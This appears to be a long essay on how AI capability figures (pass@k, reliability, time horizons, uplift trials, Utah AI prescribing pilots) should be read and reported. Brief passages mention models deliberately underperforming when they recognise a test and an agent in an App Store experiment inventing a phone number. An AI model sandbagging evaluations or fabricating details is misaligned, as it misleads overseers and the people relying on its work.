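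Codex's 70.2% was a useful preview of later performance, but not a ceiling. By May 2024, OpenAI was reporting 90.2% for GPT-4o. Even if GPT-4o solved every problem that Codex had solved in 100 tries, it must also have solved about two thirds of the problems that Codex had failed 100 times, so those failures in 2021 did not mean that a problem would stay out of reach for long.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the problems have been public since 2021, so later models may have seen solutions during training. Codex's single-attempt score of 28.8% was also a reasonable basis for predicting rapid progress on its own. To find out whether the 100-sample score added anything, someone would need results for each problem, not just total scores, to check whether the problems that Codex rarely solved became easy sooner than those it never solved.

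### How training makes rare successes common

Developers have a method that works directly on occasional successes, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It repeats a simple cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. An automatic check, such as a unit test or an answer key, marks each one right or wrong.
3. The training software adjusts the model to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

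The training cycle needs at least one right answer to reinforce. If the model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, a batch of eight answers contains a success about 8% of the time, which is the model's pass@8 on that problem. After enough batches, the model will learn to solve it. If the chance is 0.01%, fewer than one batch in a thousand contains a success, so the training has almost nothing to reinforce.

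In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Across the benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

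In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, so lucky guesses could have produced this result. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's work on the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark. For 24 of the 25 problems, the model had reached at least one answer by correct reasoning. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could, given enough attempts.

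The base model's best cases were thus a good guide to which problems training would make easier, but a poor guide to how many it would make routine. The researchers tried six training algorithms and compared each trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256. On 821 test problems, the difference stayed above 40 points for all six. Most of the gap between occasional and usual success on those problems remained after training.

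Other researchers dispute the conclusion that the base model sets the limit. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed every time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against this limit. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually used because success on easier problems can raise a model's chance of solving harder ones from practically zero to a level where training has some successes to reinforce.

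Part of the disagreement is about what counts as impossible for the base model. A base model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and a trained model that solves the problem will then seem to have gained a new ability. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models and left open whether much more training would change the result. They found that a model could exceed its base by learning from a stronger model's answers. Forecasters need to know whether today's best case is roughly the most that training can make routine or just the part that will become routine first. The HumanEval results fit the second view better, but the later models were new and larger ones, not Codex with more training.

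### From one theorem to hundreds

In 2026, AI went from a single success to repeated successes fastest on open mathematical problems. In May, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, its one success from a list of problems whose length it did not state. By the start of August, it had solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per solution but did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%.

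In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, which would be about 6% of those attempted. They add that the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because a list of 4,000 problems probably includes many harder ones.

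A constant success rate of about 9% would produce one result, then ten, then 372 from lists of 11, 108 and 4,000 problems, so the rising counts don't by themselves show a rise in ability. Results on a fixed list are better evidence of one. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four.

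The count supports the forecaster's argument. Within half a year, later results showed that the May result was not a fluke. djbinder also found no evidence that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, as a skeptic might have guessed because the unit distance and Jacobian results were both disproofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

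Partial results were also early signs of fuller ones. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, have a real part of 1/2. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any such limit below 1. On November 20, Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

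But 32 out of 100 is still a best-case figure, because a problem counts as resolved if anyone solves it with any model in any number of attempts. The count is therefore a kind of pass@k for the whole field, with an unknown *k*. The 9% rate is more useful to a mathematician who brings one problem to one model, though even that rate comes from an unreleased model and from problems that OpenAI chose.

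Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per success. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the unsuccessful attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each result took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro and cost $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a solution to an open research problem.

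### Why self-driving cars took decades

A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986. In 1995, another of the university's vehicles steered itself for 98.2% of a roughly 2,850-mile drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. Around 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took what he remembers as a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 34 years after the truck first drove itself, 25 years after the cross-country trip and about six years after Karpathy's ride.

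Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he explained the delay between a demonstration and a reliable product to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first "nine". A second nine brings it to 99% and a third to 99.9%, and in his experience each nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

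At that pace, each additional nine takes between 20 months and two and a half years, so going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years. This is steady exponential progress, since each nine cuts the failure rate by nine tenths. Driving took so long because it needs so many nines. Patel puts human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles. A car that completes 99% of ten-mile trips without a mistake makes one about every 1,000 miles, so its failure rate still has to fall by a factor of 400 to match people.

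A single perfect ride gives almost no information about how often a self-driving car fails. By the formula behind the rule of three, one success in one attempt is compatible with failure on up to 95% of rides. The early demonstrations correctly showed that cars would one day drive themselves, but gave no useful indication of when.

Patel objected that much of those decades went into teaching cars to perceive the world and cope with unfamiliar situations, which language models can now do to some extent from the start, so putting AI to work in a new job might be like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still had many gaps. He accepted that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, since copying a model doesn't require building another car. He also denied that self-driving was finished. Waymo had few cars at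 the time, they were not yet economical, and he suspected that remote staff were more involved than passengers might expect.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The cost of an error determines how many nines a task needs. Let *B* be the benefit of a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *p* the chance of success. Using the system is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

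*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

A task needs log₁₀(1 + *L*/*B*) nines of reliability, counting 90% as one nine and 99% as two, where *L* is the loss from a failure and *B* is the benefit of a success. If the loss equals the benefit, a success rate above 50% is enough. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the task needs about three nines, and at a million times it needs about six. If each nine takes about the same work, as Karpathy believes, the wait between a good demonstration and ordinary use will grow with the number of zeros in that ratio.

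*L* can fall almost to zero when answers are easy to check. If a computer can reject a false proof, a failed attempt costs only the computing. When a solution is worth 1,000 times that cost, a success rate just over 0.1% more than covers it, so a model can be useful for open problems while failing at nearly all of them. The same check also supplies the right-or-wrong signal for reinforcement learning. Self-driving cars have neither advantage on the road, because a crash can't be discarded like a false proof.

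A result can be easy to check even when it is hard to understand. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's October proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which computers check each logical step. Yet a day after the release, apparently no human understood the argument. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, could not read the paper without AI help.

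When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October results four days after their release, only 42% had a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The results without a complete certificate need slower checking by experts, so even within mathematics some best cases are much easier to use than others.

Mistakes matter more in some software tasks than in others. HumanEval's short functions come with tests, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Karpathy argued that production code is closer to driving, since one mistake can create a security hole that exposes the personal data of millions of people. Unit tests may not catch such a mistake, and an agent can write far more code in a day than a person. The two years that HumanEval took are therefore a poor guide to when agents can work unchecked on a bank's systems.

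### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Cotra's January 2026 forecast for software agents was too low. The longest 50% horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

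The January forecast extended a trend in the 50% horizon, while the March revision gave more weight to best cases. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also completed a few projects that would have taken a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Cotra noted that those projects were extremely well specified, which again made success easier to recognize.

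The one-week horizon reported in November is about 40 hours. If it refers to 50% success, it is well above Cotra's January median and equal to the 80th percentile, but far below the March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Still, relying on the steady trend seems to have led to an underestimate, and relying on the impressive new results to an overestimate.

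The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, instead overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was actually 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1, according to the AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The gain was about a fifth of what the scenario had predicted. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress. They predicted 88% for the end of 2025, but the result was 81%.

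These forecasts relied on the share of issues solved, but the AI Futures Project does not say how many attempts per issue its starting figure of 72% allowed. That figure is close to the 71.7% that OpenAI's olympiad paper gave for an early version of o3. The paper mentions five tries per issue but is ambiguous about how they counted toward the score. If that was the source, the forecast may have started from a best-case score, and later models tested on one attempt would have had to make up the difference before showing any gain.

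The same scenario's revenue prediction of $18 billion was too low, as OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion. Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

One of the scenario's predictions was either a near miss or a clear success, depending on how many attempts are allowed at each task. The prediction was that AI agents would score 65% by August 2025 on a test of operating a computer. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62% in late September. Four days later, a system that ran GPT-5 ten times on each task and picked the best attempt scored 70%.

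## Which figure suits which policy decision

In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the security flaws in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company relying on the agent to protect its systems would care most about the 23% it missed. An attacker may need only one flaw, so even a much lower figure could alarm a government worried about attacks.

If attackers and defenders use the same agent, the outcome also depends on how consistent it is. If the agent misses the same flaws every time, an attacker using it would find only flaws that the defender had already had a chance to fix. If it has a 77% chance of finding each flaw on each run, a defender who runs it once leaves 23% of the flaws open, and an attacker who runs it once will find about three quarters of those. A defender who runs it five times leaves fewer than one in a thousand open.

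### Dangerous capabilities and elicitation

A low average success rate should not reassure regulators about misuse, because a misuser can try again after each failure. If a model gives usable help in 2% of attempts, someone who makes 150 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting usable help at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can recognize a success. An intruder usually learns at once whether a break-in succeeded, but testing advice about laboratory work may take weeks. A regulator therefore needs pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, with *k* set to the number of attempts a misuser could both make and check.

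Testers also have to make sure that a low score reflects the model's limits and not their own lack of effort. Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, for example by improving the prompts, adding tools, allowing more computing power or training the model further.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A single plain prompt may be a fair test of what a casual user would get, but not of what a well-funded group could get by retraining the model. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk.

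The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act. Some developers' own safety frameworks could contain similar terms, since METR (2025) has published an example that requires state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". A margin makes sense because users may later get more out of a model than its testers did.

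The Future of Life Institute's examples of current practice include pass@5 in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts are better than one, but a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five. More attempts also won't help if a model deliberately performs worse when it recognizes a test. The Safety Report warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

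### What a trial with novices can show

In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. One way to measure how much AI would help novices is to give it to some of them and compare their work with that of novices without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to both medicine and misuse. The staff grading the results did not know which group each person was in.

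| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

In the main result, shown in the first row, four people succeeded with AI and five without. The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

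The secondary results lean toward a modest benefit from AI. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The steps are not independent evidence, because people who drop out early also miss every later step. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

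None of these averages reveals much about the most able users. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of the most talented 5% of novices from 40% to 80% but does nothing for the rest, who succeed 5% of the time. The average would rise only from 6.75% to 8.75%. A study would need about 2,800 people in each group to detect that rise reliably, yet the doubling among talented novices would matter a great deal to anyone worried about a talented misuser.

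The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions, so experts might gain more from AI than novices do. They might also gain less, since they need less help. The participants may have underused the models, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and developers have since released much stronger models.

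The average is still the right figure for estimating how many more people could do this work if everyone had access to AI. For that purpose, the trial is better evidence than the models' high scores on written biology tests, because it measured what people managed to do in a laboratory.

### Open-ended tests of best performance

Another way to look for an agent's best-case performance is to give it one long, realistic task and help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for such tests. Three of the 18 researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and several also worked on the Princeton reliability study. They see these tests as a complement to measuring reliability, which doesn't reveal the most an agent can do.

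One argument is that benchmarks can underestimate agents because of cost. An engineer at Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have agents write a C compiler, which would be too expensive to repeat on hundreds of tasks. Estimating an average requires a large sample, but one success is enough to show that something is possible. In a benchmark, an agent may also fail because of a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots) or a crashed server, which a person could deal with in minutes.

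In their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but the researchers blamed the agent for only one, when it lost track of login details they had given it.

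The agent's logs contained details that a pass-or-fail result would have left out. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Of the roughly $1,000 total cost, $975 went on checking whether Apple had replied.

This was a single attempt, after two practice runs in which the researchers had fixed problems with the setup. One success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and add that such tests can't rank models because luck may matter more than the differences between them. Other researchers also can't repeat the tests exactly. It is also hard to separate the agent's work from the helpers'. Counting the server crash as nobody's fault, for example, was a judgment call.

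How much these objections matter depends on the decision. They are decisive for a company that wants an agent to publish its apps. But Apple had reason to prepare for spam even if only 5% of submissions succeeded, because at $25 in computing per submission, a spammer would pay about $500 for each approved app. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

A success in these tests shows that a task is possible, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose poor software or gave up too soon. Governments can therefore use the tests as early warnings but not as proof that a model is safe.

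### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

When a government decides whether an AI system may work unsupervised, the worst results matter most. In 2026, Utah waived some rules so that companies could test AI systems that issue or renew prescriptions. Nolla Health runs one of these pilots, in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the waiver is not an endorsement.

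ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them each day afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

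Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This average doesn't show whether they disagreed with the rest over matters of taste or because of serious mistakes.

Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion, have pilots for renewing existing prescriptions. Physicians check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to have 250 requests checked in advance and another 1,000 afterwards.

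The rule of three gives the highest rate of serious errors compatible with a clean record at each of these points. The last column gives the chance that physicians would see at least one serious error if the true rate were one in 1,000.

| Cases reviewed | Example | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, first stage | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | Doctronic, per drug class | 1.2% | 22% |
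| 500 | Nolla, second stage | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | Legion, both stages | 0.24% | 71% |

Nolla could therefore start prescribing without prior approval when its rate of serious errors might still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for acne creams. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs, so even its worst mistakes should be fairly mild. But the same 100 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill.

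These calculations also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they caught only half, the highest compatible rates would double. Random sampling can also miss rare errors. If Doctronic's system made ten serious errors in a year, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Patients' complaints and reports of harm might reveal such errors sooner, and Legion has to report both every month.

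Legion must also meet targets for how often physicians agree with the system: more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system whose true agreement rate was 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test, and one with a true rate of 99% would have an 11% chance of failing it. A bigger weakness is that every disagreement counts equally, so a system could pass the second test with nine dangerous disagreements as easily as with nine trivial ones, unless the state also set a limit for serious errors.

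Some errors may not be visible in the reviewed cases. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, partly because patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A physician who checks a renewal against the patient's existing prescription could approve it without discovering that the patient now needs a different drug. When the pilot was approved, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim to match physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure is also reliable only to the extent that the physicians could notice such problems.

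The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defends the state's safeguards and describes each agreement as a controlled test. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) says the incidents reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring about common errors, but a few months of operation can't rule out rare, serious ones.

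In November, Utah's AI office and a state legislator published a draft law that would regulate medical AI according to when a clinician gets involved. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that an "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to. A "directive" system acts first under an approved written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system works without meaningful review. Meaningful review requires a provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient.

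If a clinician checks every output of a medical AI system, average accuracy is a reasonable guide to how much time the system will save, and safety depends on how many of its errors the clinician catches. Without that check, patients are exposed to serious errors at the rate the system makes them.

### Economic policy and the cost of checking

A finance ministry estimating the effect of AI on growth needs an average, because time saved in one office offsets time wasted in another. The average should cover real work, weighted by the hours people spend on each kind of task, and include the time they spend checking and correcting the AI's output.

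The Safety Report cites mixed evidence on whether AI speeds up programming. In some studies, developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20% to 30% faster. In another, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was making them more productive. Workers surveyed about how much time AI saves them could therefore report a saving when AI is slowing them down.

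The effect on programming as a whole depends on the mix of work, so averaging these results would not give it. If AI cut the time for work that makes up 70% of programming time by a quarter and added 19% to the rest, total programming time would fall by about 12%. If the proportions were reversed, it would rise by about 6%.

Benchmark scores usually leave out the work of correcting an AI's output. The Safety Report cites a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before it was usable in a real project. An economist who treated every passed test as a finished piece of work would overestimate the savings. GDPval's estimates of time saved do include the time a human spends on review.

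An economy-wide average is also a poor guide to who needs help. When the Safety Report came out in February 2026, early evidence showed no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A labor ministry planning retraining would need figures for those workers.

### How official wording can mislead

The Safety Report, which more than 100 experts helped produce for governments, repeatedly describes AI performance as "jagged". It notes that systems can answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in a picture, and that a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's entire task. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US and 12% of those about Ethiopia. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning test results don't reliably predict how useful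 or risky a system will be in practice.

Readers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report could get very different ideas of what coding agents could do, depending on whether they read its list of key developments or its press release. According to the list, agents could "reliably" complete tasks about half an hour long. The press release, in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), refers to tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours".

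Both descriptions apparently come from METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which are a little over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The main text of the report gives both success rates, but neither summary does. An official who read only the press release might not realize that agents failed about half of the longer tasks. "Reliably" is also too strong a word for an 80% success rate, which means failing one task in five.

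The report's forecast for 2030 has a similar problem. It predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, agents would be able to complete software tasks that take people "multiple days". By November 2026, news stories were describing agents that could do a week's work, so a legislator might conclude that the forecast had come true more than three years early.

Much of that difference could come from using different success rates. If GPT-5's horizons doubled every seven months until the start of 2030, they would reach about two working weeks at 80% success and 11 working weeks at 50%. "Multiple days" is closer to the 80% figure, while the week reported in November was probably measured at 50%. Progress in 2026 was much faster than the forecast assumed, but comparing the two phrases directly overstates the difference.

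The report also underestimated AI in places. One of its tables lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematics problems "that require novel insight". Three months after publication, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Saying that AI "cannot" do something is a claim about its best result, though the entry may have fairly described what models usually managed in 2025. The report itself warns that it is hard to prove that a system lacks an ability.

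## What a capability report should state

Officials who read only one of the International AI Safety Report's two summaries would have understood it better if it had included a success rate. Governments, researchers and medical journals have published rules or proposals for what reports on AI should include, but nearly all are voluntary.

### Government guidance

The main US document is AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as voluntary and invited comments until the end of March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

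NIST's draft best practices cover how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors with scores and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure. On worst results, it notes only that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best or worst cases. It treats the number of runs per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty.

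Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team that ran the Princeton reliability study, asks for more. It recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement and reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average. It also asks that claims specify whether a person will check the system's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough with a checker but not without one. Finally, it warns that faulty answer keys in benchmarks can distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy, because an agent that is confident and correct will be marked as overconfident if the key is wrong.

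Several governments have since agreed on guidance that includes some of these ideas. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026) in July. The network's members are institutes in nine countries and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* advises testers to run each item several times, report the uncertainty and state how they combined the runs, for example by pass@k, a majority vote or the mean. It recommends the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

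To prevent a common kind of best-case claim, the network also says that testers who adjust prompts and settings to raise a score should do so on one part of the benchmark and report the score from another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score. On a 200-question test, that would leave 40 to 60 questions, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 to 16 points. A developer with a small benchmark therefore has to choose between a slightly inflated score and a very imprecise one.

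The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the detail on testing agents to other documents. It also omits studies of uplift (how much AI helps people do a task), such as the biology trial with novices. NIST has begun to address uplift in a separate draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

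The EU's code of practice is the closest thing to a binding rule. Companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and externally valid, meaning that the results should hold in real use.

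Voluntary standards can have some force once a company claims to follow them. NIST is preparing a possible standard for the documents that developers publish about their systems, and *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for those documents. In a standards draft, NIST explains that "shall" creates no legal duty, but that a claim to conform is valid only if the developer has met the requirements, which would give outsiders a claim they could check.

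### Proposals from researchers

Miller proposes reporting a standard error with every score, and gives a formula that separates variation between cases from variation between runs. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent. If a test has several questions about each passage of text, the true standard error can be more than three times as large as that formula gives.

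Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose both score about 80% on the same 500 questions. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 points. But models tend to miss the same questions, and if their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.8 points. This comparison requires no further testing, since the developer already has the results for each question.

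A precise score can still come with an exaggerated description. Oh found that often more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences claim "state-of-the-art" performance in their abstracts. Oh prefers phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with the win rate and effect size, because readers may take even "ranks first" to mean that a model is better in general. Individual researchers have little reason to change their wording, since bold claims help papers get published. Oh therefore wants conferences to ask about such claims in their submission checklists and reviewer instructions.

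A report could also replace the single score with a band. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, which differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method. One version of Google's Gemma 4 scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the setup. Parupudi recommends publishing the band with "robust accuracy", the share of questions a model gets right in all 26 setups. No model's robust accuracy was above 21.5%.

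Robust accuracy works like pass^26, with setups in place of repeated runs. Adding setups cannot raise robust accuracy or narrow the band, so two bands are comparable only if they come from the same setups. Two of the 26 setups ignored what the model wrote and scored the option it rated most probable, which is common in testing software but unlike how people use a chatbot. Parupudi acknowledges that these two account for much of the effect of the scoring method and that the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

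Parupudi's advice to compare models only on questions that both answer stably is less convincing. Neighboring models in the ranking had only 72 to 336 such questions in common. One model could beat the other on a question only by getting it right in all 26 setups while the other got it wrong in all 26. Such a strict standard can be expected to produce near-ties even if one model is clearly better in ordinary use.

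The case for disclosing the setup is much stronger. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) changed where the instruction appeared in the prompt for five small models. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points on two tests of classifying short texts, but did not fall consistently on reasoning tests. They write that evaluation reports almost never state where the instruction goes.

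They also found a fault in their own grading software. When they asked models to reason step by step, measured accuracy on a science test fell from at least 70% to below 20%, mostly because the software looked for the answer in the wrong place. A reader who knew only the score would have concluded that reasoning made the models worse.

STREAM, proposed in 2025 by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with those related to chemical and biological weapons. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and provided a three-page template. Under STREAM, developers should report, among other things, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the elicitation methods and a human baseline. The standard is voluntary, but outsiders can use it to judge whether a report contains enough detail.

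### Reporting rules in medicine

Medical researchers have had a checklist for clinical trials, called CONSORT, since the 1990s. Oh sees it as a model for AI research because it improved practice by making researchers report their existing experiments honestly, without requiring new ones.

CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. Researchers should state which version of the system they tested and how people used its output, and should analyze its errors or explain why they didn't. A trial that reported only average accuracy would not meet the last requirement. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies of language models in medicine and has 19 main items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Journals can make either checklist a condition of publication, though neither is law.

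There is some evidence that medical researchers follow these norms even without enforcement. In 2024, Martindale and colleagues checked 65 randomized trials of medical AI against the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. The median trial reported 90% of the items, although only ten trials mentioned using the checklist and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Researchers often left out certain items, including the version of the AI system. Developers' announcements may well be less complete, because they don't go through peer review.

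### What current reports leave out

Compliance outside medicine is uneven. Oh cites a 2024 review by Reuel and colleagues as evidence that most AI benchmarks don't report statistical significance. But the main chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers UK and US government tests of the Chinese model's hacking abilities, includes 95% confidence intervals. Chatbot Arena also publishes margins of error for its ratings, so even a constantly changing leaderboard can report them.

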